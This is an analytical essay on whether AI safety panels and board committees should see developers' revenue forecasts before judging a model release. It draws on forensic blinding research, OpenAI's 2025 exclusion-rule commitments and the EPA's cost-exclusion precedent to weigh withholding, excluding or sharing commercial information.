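# Should AI safety panels see developers' commercial forecasts?

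## What safety panels do and how commercial forecasts reach them

A safety panel is a group of experts or directors that assesses whether an AI system is safe enough to release, and either advises on the release or decides it. Its members read test results and question the staff who produced them, and they sometimes attach conditions to their verdict. The developer also has commercial forecasts, which are estimates of its future revenue, users, market share or valuation. Many of these forecasts assume that the release will go ahead on time. It is unclear whether panel members should see them. Members who know that a month's delay would cost the company a lot of money may find the test results more reassuring than they should. But without any knowledge of the company's plans, they may not know how many people a fault would affect.

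OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements slow releases, and that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its standards. But California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These initial allegations are not court findings.

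### Four kinds of panel

Panels differ mainly in who appoints them and what they can do. A committee of a company's board of directors has the most power, because directors can overrule management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the business, can halt a release it finds unsafe (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025).

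Company advisory councils have less authority. Management picks the members, who may be paid, and is usually free to ignore their advice. A current example is OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside specialists who advise on how its products affect users' mental health. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes how Axon, a maker of police equipment, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. A company can choose to give an advisory body real authority, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram.

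Outside reviewers and auditors work for separate organisations and examine a developer's systems by agreement with the developer. They report their findings but have no vote. Staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire do this at OpenAI as "embedded assessors", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Governments also set up panels. The European Union has a scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the officials who enforce its AI Act. The United States has no close equivalent. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme under which the government may scrutinise advanced models before release. It also describes a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, but senior officials run the force and it is not a body of independent experts.

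One developer may answer to several of these bodies at once. OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in 2026. Their protest, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, was addressed to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group (which reviews test results and makes recommendations to the company's leadership) and a Mission Advisory Council. A forecast that a company withholds from one body can therefore reach it through another.

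More such bodies are planned. In September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company is to have an independent board committee and an outside auditor or evaluator, whose reports will go to the committee. The Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so in effect each company will choose who checks it.

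### What a forecast contains and how it arrives

A commercial forecast for a new model is typically a spreadsheet with a written explanation. It sets out expected subscribers and business customers by quarter, the revenue they would bring, the cost of the computing power to serve them, and the market share the developer hopes to take from rivals. It may also estimate market reaction, meaning how investors, customers and competitors would respond to the release, to a delay or to a bad safety verdict. The same file usually includes an exposure forecast, which estimates how many people will use the system, how often and for what. A safety panel can use the exposure forecast to assess risk. Risk, in the definition that Schuett and colleagues adopt, combines the probability of harm with its severity, and severity depends partly on how many people a fault can reach. But anybody who sees the user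 numbers can also use them to estimate revenue.

Commercial forecasts would reach a safety panel most directly through its briefing papers. Many directors work part-time and, as Schuett and colleagues point out, rely on management for information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) states that OpenAI staff compile a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on the planned protections. Anthropic sends similar reports to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. As described, these reports are technical, so revenue estimates would more likely appear in a covering memo or in the papers for the next board meeting. The person who decides which of these documents members receive therefore controls whether the estimates reach them this way.

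Forecasts can also reach a panel through shared board seats, without passing through the gatekeeper. The SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the board of OpenAI's for-profit arm, but he has the right to observe all its meetings. The committee's other three members also sat on the OpenAI board when O'Brien wrote in November 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has since joined both the nonprofit's board and the committee, as he explained in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). A for-profit board routinely discusses budgets, sales and fundraising, so an observer who attends for the safety items is likely to hear those discussions too.

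Forecasts can also reach a panel through staff presentations. Presenters generally work for the company, sometimes on the product under review, and a remark about a large customer waiting for the model amounts to a small forecast, one that may never appear in the minutes. How much of this talk outside reviewers hear depends on their access to the company's offices and internal tools. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR's staff at Anthropic have office space and internal tools there. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one researcher complained that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

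Panel members can learn about a developer's commercial interests without a document or a conversation. A panel that has to report by Thursday on a product due out on Monday can infer that a delay would be expensive. A member who owns shares or options in the developer has a personal stake in the forecast, whether or not they see it. Members can also follow the news, which in January 2023 included reports that OpenAI had raised $10 billion from Microsoft. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, a market reaction that Schuett and colleagues cite as an example of commercial pressure on safety.

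A gatekeeper can remove commercial forecasts from the panel's papers and tell presenters not to mention them, but cannot hide that there is a launch date or stop members reading newspapers. Members will therefore always know that delay costs the company money. The company can realistically withhold only the amount, which has a specific role in the panel's decision.

### Two questions and a delay rule

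A panel may have to judge how likely and how severe a harm would be, and it may also have to judge whether the release is worth the risk. Test results, knowledge of how people misuse software and experience of past failures help it assess likelihood and severity. The developer's revenue is relevant to that assessment only insofar as it reflects the number of users. Whether the release is worthwhile depends on what would be lost by waiting and on a value judgment about how much risk to the public is acceptable in exchange for a given benefit, and to whom.

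A simple rule connects the two. Let *p* be the probability that releasing now causes a harm which a delay would prevent, *L* the loss if the harm occurs, and *C* the cost of the delay. The developer should delay if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

In a hypothetical case, a developer's new model has a flaw that engineers could fix in a month. The panel puts the chance of a serious accident at 2% and the loss at $1 billion, so the expected loss is $20 million. The month's delay would cost $15 million, which is less than the expected loss, so the rule favours waiting.

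Now suppose the members have seen the $15 million figure, and knowing it lowers their probability estimate to 1%. The expected loss falls to $10 million, so the panel now advises release. The minutes will contain a 1% estimate from qualified experts, but nobody who reads them can tell whether it came from the tests or from the cost of delay, and the experts may not know either. Tests can rarely distinguish a 1% chance of a rare accident from a 2% chance, so there is little evidence to check the estimate against.

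The error is a kind of double counting. The cost of delay belongs on the right-hand side of the rule, where everyone can see and dispute it, but here it has also affected the left-hand side, where it passes for a technical judgement. The decision changes when *p* crosses *C* divided by *L*, or 1.5%, so a member who knows both figures can work out which estimate will produce which decision. A member who distrusts the developer could use the same knowledge to force a delay by raising an honest 1% to 2%. The severity estimate is just as easy to skew. If *p* stays at 2% but the estimated loss drops from $1 billion to $700 million, the expected loss is $14 million, which is below the $15 million cost of delay, and the model is released.

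The rule assumes that the delay would remove the risk completely. If a month's work would remove only half of it, the benefit of waiting is $10 million and the company should release even at the original 2%. The rule also treats a dollar lost by the public as equal to a dollar lost by the developer, although the developer may never have to pay for the harm it causes, and it gives no extra weight to irreversible disasters. These simplifications affect where the threshold should lie, but correcting them would not make a bias in *p* any easier to see.

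Real panels rarely write down anything so explicit. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that states its tolerance for risk as probability multiplied by severity. OpenAI comes closer than most. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not state how high a chance of such harm it would tolerate. A panel without stated numbers may report only that a model is "safe enough", which answers both questions at once. Any influence of the commercial stakes is then harder still to detect, because there is no recorded 2% to compare with a later 1%.

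In principle, the panel could estimate the harm and leave the weighing to someone else. At OpenAI, the leadership already makes the final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risks, and the board can reverse them. But some panels have a wider job. Schuett and colleagues list commercial strategy and fundraising among the subjects an ethics board might advise on, and a board could hardly advise on those without seeing the forecasts.

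### How much independent oversight exists

All this matters only where a panel is separate from the people who own the forecast, and most developers' published policies provide for little separation. In a study published in December 2025 and later revised, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers, the documents in which companies explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which covers oversight, was 20%.

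| Form of oversight | Scores in Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Board committee responsible for risk | OpenAI 90%, Naver 90%, Anthropic 25%; the other nine 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic 75%, Google DeepMind 10%; the other ten 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%, Anthropic 25%, G42 25%; seven of the twelve 0% |
| External audit or review | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%; the others 25% or less |

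Two of the twelve developers describe a board committee with clear responsibility for AI risk. Even the better scores need some discounting. For example, Anthropic's external reviews cover whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

The scores are based only on documents, and a company may have a working committee that its framework never mentions, or a good framework that its executives ignore. The authors worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers, and three of the six also helped write the standard from which the criteria derive. A different standard could change the percentages a good deal, but most frameworks would still not describe a board committee. If the six signatories of the Accord keep their promise, such committees will become much more common. Until then, in many companies the executives who hold the forecast also make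 the safety decision, and there is no separate panel to withhold the forecast from.

A developer that has a safety panel can take four main approaches to what the panel should know. It could withhold commercial forecasts from members so that the stakes cannot influence their estimates of harm. It could show them the forecasts but forbid them to give commercial considerations any weight. It could share all its commercial information, on the grounds that members need it to judge how far a harm would spread and what would be lost by delaying a release. Or it could treat information sharing as secondary and concentrate on who appoints the members, who pays them and whether they can stop a release.

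## The case for keeping forecasts from panel members

The first argument for withholding forecasts is that they could bias the panel's estimate of harm. A revenue forecast has no bearing on whether a system is dangerous, but an expert who sees one may read the test results more favourably, usually without noticing. The expert cannot undo this bias by declaring it or by resolving to ignore the figure, so the surest remedy is to withhold the forecast.

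### Which facts are relevant

Forensic scientists have had to define relevance carefully, because police files contain many facts unrelated to the evidence an examiner is studying. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, gives a formal test. Let *E* be the evidence, and let *H* and *A* be two competing explanations of it. A fact is irrelevant to the examiner's task if it changes neither P(*E*|*H*), the probability of the evidence if *H* is true, nor P(*E*|*A*), its probability if *A* is true. For example, a suspect's confession is irrelevant to a fingerprint examiner, because two prints from the same finger will look alike whether or not the suspect confessed. But an examiner comparing a shoe with a footprint should know that police collected the shoe six months after the crime, because the owner may have worn down the sole in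 the meantime.

The same test works for an AI system. Suppose a safe model would produce the observed test results 50% of the time and a dangerous one 5% of the time. These percentages are the same whether the developer expects to earn $200 million from the model or $2 billion. They would change if the panel learned that engineers had trained the model on the test questions, because a dangerous model would then pass much more often. The panel therefore needs the training history but not the revenue forecast.

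Some forensic commentators defend letting examiners use facts irrelevant to their task, such as a confession. A confession makes guilt more likely, so an examiner who relies on it may get more cases right. Thompson accepts that this can happen, but points out that the court then counts the confession twice, once directly and once through the fingerprint match. This defence doesn't apply to revenue forecasts, because high expected sales do not make a model safer. If anything, they suggest a more capable model with more users, which would be a reason for caution.

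A small change in an expert's standards can make the expert's conclusions much less reliable. A fingerprint examiner declares a match when two prints look similar enough, and nobody measures how similar that is. Thompson fitted a statistical model to an earlier study of examiners and found that, at their usual threshold, they were about 500 times as likely to declare a match when the prints came from the same finger as when they did not. If the examiners lowered their threshold by roughly one standard deviation, the ratio would fall to about 39, but they would still report an "identification" to the court. Thompson offers this as a conceptual illustration and admits that there is little information about thresholds in real casework. The example shows why a shift in an AI panel's idea of "safe enough" could matter even if no member noticed it, though the figures cannot show how large a shift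 seeing forecasts would cause.

### Why good intentions are not enough

The cognitive scientist Itiel Dror has spent years studying bias among forensic experts. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) argues that even honest and competent people have a "bias blind spot" that leaves them unable to see their own biases. Experience does not protect them and can make the bias worse, since experts rely more on what they expect to find. Dror also says that people cannot overcome bias by willpower, and that trying to suppress it can strengthen it. Because a judge who rules a piece of evidence inadmissible has already seen it, Dror recommends that a different judge hear the case.

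Another weakness of declaring the influence is that readers who learn a panel member saw the forecast know to be suspicious, but not how much to correct for it. *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* says that, intuitively, the most effective way to avoid being biased by information is not to have it.

Dror's article reviews earlier research and contains no new data. Most of that research concerns police work and the courts, so applying it to AI panels is an extrapolation. However, he argues that experts are more open to bias when they have more discretion, and a panel judging whether a new model could help someone build a weapon has a great deal of discretion.

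### Robertson's blind expertise

The American law professor Christopher Robertson designed a full system for blinding paid experts in *Blind Expertise* (2010). In American civil cases each side usually chooses and pays its own expert witness. Lawyers can often predict what an expert will say from past cases, so they can pick a favourable one at the first attempt. Robertson's *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* cites a study of doctors who often testified about brain injuries at birth, which found that only 21% of them divided their work roughly evenly between plaintiffs and defendants. Experts may also adjust their opinions to suit the client after they are hired.

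Robertson puts an intermediary between the lawyer and the expert. The lawyer pays in advance and specifies the expert's qualifications. The intermediary then selects someone without favouring either side, for example at random from a list of people it has screened for competence. The expert receives the facts of the case without learning which side wants the opinion, confirms that nothing necessary is missing, and writes a report. The lawyer sees the report only after the core opinion is fixed in writing.

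If the opinion is unfavourable, the lawyer may keep it secret and hire an ordinary expert instead. But a lawyer who uses a blinded opinion in court must also disclose every other blinded opinion obtained on the same question. Jonah Gelbach, another law professor, objected that some litigants would keep requesting opinions until they got the one they wanted. Robertson replied that a second opinion costs money and will probably agree with the first, and that two blinded experts who disagree would do little to persuade a jury. The jury would also see all the blinded opinions, so the tactic could not mislead it.

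Some evidence suggests that jurors find blinded experts more persuasive. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial. According to the Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, a guide for lawyers adapted from Robertson's work, blinded experts more than doubled the odds of a favourable verdict for either party. These results do not establish that blinded experts are right more often, which is what a safety panel would want to know.

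*Blinding as a Solution to Institutional Corruption* proposes hiding the client's identity from the expert. In it, Robertson divides an expert's dependence on a funder into the money itself, the funder's choice of expert, and the expert's identification with the funder. A safety panel nearly always knows who its client is, and a developer that only withholds its forecasts leaves all three in place. This is a much weaker form of blinding than Robertson's, because it hides only the size of the stakes.

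The full version would suit some outside reviewers better than a standing panel. The MPL Association's *Bias in Radiology Litigation* calls expert blinding impractical in most medical cases because of the nature of medical records, but well suited to radiology, where the dispute is usually about how to interpret an image. A transcript of a safety test is a little like an X-ray, so an intermediary could remove the names from several developers' transcripts and ask one expert to mark the dangerous answers. The expert might still recognise a model by its style, and would not see how the developer had set up the test. The disclosure rule would also have to be stricter than Robertson's, which lets a litigant withhold a bad report. The panel should receive every report, because letting developers withhold bad ones would defeat the purpose of the review.

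### Recording a judgement before seeing the rest

Sometimes an expert needs a fact that may also bias them. A fingerprint examiner eventually has to look at the suspect's print, but knowing what it looks like can affect what they see in a smudged print from the crime scene. After the Madrid train bombings, senior FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) reports that the examiners had compared the two prints side by side without first evaluating each on its own. The examiners who verified the match already knew the original examiner's conclusion.

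*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015), a letter to a forensic journal, sets out a procedure for such cases called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone, writes down its features and states how confident they are about them before seeing the suspect's print. An earlier version of the method let examiners change their notes freely afterwards, provided they documented the changes. The letter proposes tighter limits, on the grounds that documenting a biased change makes it easier to see but does not prevent it.

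The letter offers several ways to set those limits. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete them. It could also make the rule depend on confidence. Examiners can reasonably revise a judgement they marked as doubtful, but if they were certain, a second examiner should review the evidence blind, or the laboratory should forbid the change. Where many initial judgements are doubtful, several examiners could assess the print independently and reach a consensus before any of them sees the suspect's print.

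Dror and another colleague later extended the method to other kinds of decision. The extended version ranks each item in a file by how strongly it could push the expert towards a conclusion, how many ways it can be interpreted, and how relevant it is to the task. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate common items on scales from 1 to 5. They give a crime-scene sample 1 for biasing power and 1 for irrelevance. They give 5 on both scales to an analyst's knowledge that the result is key to someone's case, which is probably the nearest forensic equivalent to knowing that a launch depends on the verdict. These ratings are their own judgements, and for the analyst's knowledge they list only one study, of DNA analysts.

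### Adapting the procedure to an AI release

Robertson wrote for the courts, and Dror and his colleagues wrote for crime laboratories, so applying their methods to a safety panel is an adaptation. Blinding the panel need not deprive the developer of any information. *Why Blinding?* (2016), a chapter in a book Robertson co-edited, explains that blinding typically divides a task so that different people hold different information while the system as a whole still meets its goals. Here, the executives would keep the forecasts and the panel would work without them.

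Before a developer submits a model, the panel agrees a written list of which kinds of document it will see and when. This avoids an argument over every awkward document when a launch is close. The developer then sends its entire file to a gatekeeper, who sorts it according to the list. Many documents will contain both material the panel may see and material it may not. If a spreadsheet has expected users in one column and revenue in the next, the gatekeeper copies out only the users. Staff who are due to address the panel submit their slides to the gatekeeper to be sorted in the same way.

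The gatekeeper might sort a typical file like this:

| Item | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Shown at the start | They are the main evidence of what the system can do and whether its safeguards work. |
| Incident logs | Shown at the start, without customers' names or contract values | Past failures help members judge how often the system will fail and how badly. A large customer's name would hint at the cost of a delay. |
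| Expected users | Delayed until members have estimated how often the system will cause harm per million uses | Members need the number to estimate total harm, but could also use it to estimate revenue. A broad range, such as 10 to 30 million, may be enough. |
| Revenue forecast | Withheld if the panel only assesses risk; delayed until it has recorded its estimate if it also decides on release | Revenue does not affect the chance of harm, but it is part of the cost of delay. |
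| Launch date | Delayed until the panel has recorded its estimate and conditions | Members can say how long they need for the review without knowing the date. They may need it later to check whether engineers can meet the conditions in time. |
| Competitor's release | Delayed until the panel has recorded its estimate | It does not change what this system can do. It may affect the final decision, because holding back a capability that people can already get elsewhere prevents less harm. |
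| Expected share-price effect | Withheld | It has no bearing on harm to the public, and a member who owns shares could use it to calculate a personal gain. |

The expected number of users is the hardest item to place in the review, because it is also safety evidence. Members need it to finish their assessment, but they should do as much as they can before they see it, as a fingerprint examiner should before seeing the suspect's print. A description of who will use the system, and for what, belongs with the test results at the start, because members cannot estimate a failure rate without it. A chatbot for children, for example, will fail in different ways from one for programmers.

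This arrangement gives the gatekeeper a lot of power. A gatekeeper who reports to the product manager could remove a worrying test result by labelling it commercial, and the panel would never know. Robertson's intermediary faces a similar temptation, and the Civil Jury Project lists several safeguards. The intermediary serves both plaintiffs and defendants, separates the staff who choose experts from those who deal with lawyers, and swears an affidavit describing how it chose the expert. It also depends on its reputation for neutrality, which gives it a commercial reason to stay honest.

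The panel would do better to appoint an outside gatekeeper to decide what to withhold from members, ideally from an organisation that does the same work for several developers, because a gatekeeper inside a developer has only one client. The gatekeeper would keep a register with a neutral description of each withheld item and the reason for withholding it, and any member could challenge an entry. If it is unclear whether an item bears on safety, the panel should see it. After the panel decides, an auditor with no vote would compare the complete file with what the members received. But the auditor can only examine what the developer handed over, so these measures offer little protection if the developer leaves a bad result out of the file.

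Even an honest gatekeeper cannot stop members guessing the stakes from public news, and for a famous company they may have a rough idea of what a delay would cost. Withholding the exact amount is still useful. In the hypothetical case of the month-long fix, a member who does not know the cost of the delay cannot calculate the 1.5% threshold, and will find it harder to choose an estimate that produces the desired result. But this only makes deliberate manipulation harder, because a member who hopes the launch will go ahead can be biased by that hope without knowing the precise figure.

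Some members will know far more than newspapers report. The chair of OpenAI's SSC may observe every meeting of the for-profit board, so a gatekeeper who controls only the committee's papers cannot keep the forecasts from him. He could leave those meetings when the directors discuss revenue, or let other members make the first risk estimate. Dror recommends something similar for autopsies. A pathologist cannot avoid seeing the dead person's race, but a colleague who does not know it can examine the X-rays. A panel whose members know too much could likewise ask an outside expert to read anonymised test transcripts, then compare the expert's conclusions with its own.

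After studying the file, each member privately writes down a probability of harm, its likely severity and a level of confidence. They do this before the discussion so that the most senior person's estimate does not influence the others. The panel then agrees a joint estimate and lists its conditions for release, such as a particular safeguard or a limit on the number of users. The panel should record the conditions at this stage because members who later learn the cost of a delay could weaken them without changing the probability. The secretary then dates and locks the record.

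A panel that only assesses risk can stop there and send its estimate to the executives or directors who will decide. If the panel has to decide itself, the gatekeeper now gives it the delayed items. Members may revise the estimate, but they must date each change and justify it with evidence about the system. If they were confident in the original estimate, an expert who has not seen the commercial facts reviews the change.

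In the hypothetical case, the members would record their 2% estimate before learning that a delay would cost $15 million. If one of them then proposed 1%, the others could ask which test result had prompted the change. They could still vote to release the model at 2%, but they would have to defend that openly as a decision about acceptable risk. The procedure would not help if a member had guessed the cost beforehand and written 1% from the start, because there would be no revision to explain. But if an outside expert had read the transcripts without knowing whose model it was and estimated 2%, the panel would at least have a reason to question the lower figure.

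## The case for letting members see forecasts but forbidding them to weigh them

Forecasts are hard to keep from a board committee whose members also approve the company's budget. An exclusion rule avoids this difficulty by letting members know the commercial facts but forbidding them to treat those facts as reasons for or against a release. A director may read that a month's delay would cost the company $15 million, but must vote as if it would cost nothing.

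This removes *C*, the company's cost of delay, from the right-hand side of the delay rule. Something has to replace it, because a panel that ignored every cost of waiting would have to delay every model with an avoidable risk. If members may consider only the public interest, they should replace *C* with whatever the public would lose by waiting. Suppose that in the hypothetical case of the month-long fix, users would lose benefits worth $5 million. The threshold for delay then falls from 1.5% to 0.5%. A panel that puts the chance of an accident at 1% should now wait, even though the expected harm of $10 million is smaller than the company's $15 million loss.

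### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

The main AI example is OpenAI's conversion of its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's first plan would have stopped the nonprofit from overseeing the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed for changes, and OpenAI revised the plan so that the nonprofit kept control. In October 2025, both officials agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

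The exclusion rule is in paragraph 8 of the memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). In safety and security matters, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The paragraph also covers everything SSC members do in that role.

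Paragraphs 9 and 11 give the committee its power. A contract with the PBC gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

Paragraph 10 keeps the committee's chair off the PBC's board but lets him attend every meeting of the board and its committees. He also receives everything the board regularly receives, plus any additional material it gets on safety and security. Company boards regularly receive budgets and revenue forecasts, so in practice the chair is entitled to read the figures that paragraph 8 forbids him to weigh. Management could perhaps withhold a one-off commercial paper, such as the valuation for a particular deal, but he could still attend the meeting where the directors discussed it.

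Two other paragraphs deal with directors' divided loyalties. Paragraph 14 required that, within a year, a second director besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paragraph 21 requires directors who sit on both boards to attend yearly training on their duties to each. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training, so an officer of the business helps teach directors to set its interests aside.

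Delaware obtained similar commitments, including the exclusion rule and the chair's right to information. Both states restricted the reasons directors may act on, but neither tried to keep commercial facts from the people who judge safety.

The arrangement is much stricter than the one OpenAI started with. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee that May, its job was to make recommendations to the full board. The four directors who led it included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so the person most responsible for the company's commercial plans was also advising on safety. Altman has since left the committee.

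### The air-quality precedent

American environmental law has an older exclusion rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit common pollutants to the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. After the agency tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles in 1997, truckers, other businesses and several states sued, arguing that it should have considered what the new limits would cost. The Court unanimously held that the agency may not consider cost when it sets these limits. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that other parts of the Act expressly tell the agency to consider cost, so Congress was unlikely to have omitted it here by oversight.

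EPA officials know roughly what a major new standard would cost, because presidential orders require the agency to estimate it. The agency publishes this figure with a statement that the estimate played no part in setting the limit. States may consider cost later, when they choose which factories, power stations and vehicles must cut their emissions. A safety panel could similarly decide how safe a model must be without regard to cost, and leave engineers to find the cheapest way to make it that safe.

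The Court also had to explain what stops the EPA from setting every limit at zero, since scientists may not be able to identify a completely safe level of ozone. It read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no stricter than necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer added in a separate opinion that the agency may consider how much risk people ordinarily tolerate and whether a stricter limit would itself damage health. So even with cost excluded, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's directors have less guidance on this than the EPA, because a mission to benefit all of humanity could support either a cautious or a bold release policy.

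The EPA's rule is also easier to enforce. The agency has to publish its reasons and evidence, and businesses or health groups can challenge a standard in court. Scalia wrote that if a challenger could prove the agency was secretly weighing costs, a court would have grounds to throw out the standard. OpenAI's memorandum applies only to its two parties, so a member of the public who suspected the same of the SSC would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

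Politicians can still get around the EPA's rule. In 2011 President Obama asked the agency to withdraw a stricter ozone limit it had drafted, citing the need to reduce regulatory burdens while the economy recovered. He also noted that another review was due in 2013. Even if agency officials had followed the law, the public would still have waited longer for the new limit because of its cost. An AI developer's executives could similarly influence a safety committee if they decide which questions reach it.

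### Arguments for the rule

A member who can read the forecasts is better able to notice commercial pressure. Suppose a sales contract promises a customer the new model on 1 March, but the original test plan ran until 10 March. Staff then present a shorter plan that ends in February. A member who has seen the contract can ask whether the promised date is the reason for the change. A member who hasn't may assume that the engineers needed less time than expected.

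The rule also gives members a clear basis for objecting. If a director says in a meeting that a delay would ruin the quarter's results, a colleague can reply that the rule forbids weighing them. Without the rule, the colleague would have to argue that the risk matters more than the quarter's results, and might lose. An employee who hears an executive make the same remark to the committee can cite the rule in a complaint.

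Directors who want to stop a release also gain some legal protection. The directors of an ordinary Delaware PBC have to balance investors' financial interests against the company's public purpose, so investors can complain that they got the balance wrong. At OpenAI, a director can answer that the charter forbade any balancing on a question of safety. However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that stockholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board have no PBC seat to lose, which is a good reason to have more than one of them on the committee.

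An exclusion rule also means that nobody has to sort the file into commercial and technical documents, so nobody can hide a bad test result by labelling it commercial. But the developer has to trust members to ignore a figure they have just read, and Dror doubts that people can do this.

### The committee's first year

Most of what the public knows about the SSC's decisions comes from testimony that its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, quotes his testimony. Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

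This is good evidence that the committee can delay a model and sometimes does, but much weaker evidence about the exclusion rule, because the public does not know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. Executives may not have resisted because they accept the committee's authority, or because the committee has only asked for delays the company could easily afford. A week's delay to a minor product and a three-month delay to a flagship model would each count as one request.

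When Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, announced that he would also be a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Like Kolter, he can therefore hear its discussions of budgets and sales. He remains an adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. Recusal restricts a person much more than an exclusion rule does, because it removes them from the decision entirely.

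Christiano's appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, met the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy review published a year after the agreements, says OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on the PBC's board as well. Every SSC member is either a PBC director or an observer at PBC board meetings, so OpenAI could not keep commercial forecasts from the committee without changing this arrangement.

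Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain made overlapping boards one of its main criticisms. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, had joined both boards in July. The OpenAI Foundation presented them as leaders with experience of how technology changes industries. Not For Private Gain objected that both companies are customers important enough for OpenAI to profile on its website. A customer may want a new model on time even if it owns no shares in the developer. Paragraph 8 covers that interest too, because it excludes "any other interest" as well as the stockholders'.

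The campaigners also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the memorandum obliges the PBC to supply the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have been thinking of the SSC. Still, a committee without its own staff must rely on employees of the business for most of its facts, and paragraph 8 mentions directors but not employees.

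Another criticism is that OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security". The exclusion rule applies only to matters in that category, so whoever classifies a decision also determines whether revenue may count. The category plainly includes a decision to release a model that can write computer viruses. It is less clear whether it includes a cut in the monitoring budget or a contract with the Pentagon, which is one of the decisions that Not For Private Gain asks about. Two documents that might settle the question, the board resolution listing the committee's powers and its contract with the PBC, were not public in September 2026. In November OpenAI wrote that its judgements on whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be" overseen by the SSC, so it is unclear how many of them the committee sees.

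Not For Private Gain went through the commitments one by one and rated OpenAI's compliance in September 2026:

| Commitment | Rating | Basis for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mission counts in safety matters (paragraph 8) | Potentially noncompliant | The charter contains the rule, but safety incidents during the year cast doubt on the company's priorities. |
| SSC's approval right (9) | Presumed compliant | The SSC is still a committee of the nonprofit, but the contract is not public. |
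| Chair's access to PBC meetings (10) | Presumed compliant | Kolter is still chair and presumably has access. |
| Power to halt releases (11) | Compliant | Kolter testified about the delays. |
| Second nonprofit-only director (14) | To be determined | OpenAI had not yet named one; Christiano's appointment followed. |
| Annual public report on the mission (17) | To be determined | OpenAI had not yet published one. |
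| Training on dual duties (21) | Presumed compliant | Nobody has confirmed it publicly. |

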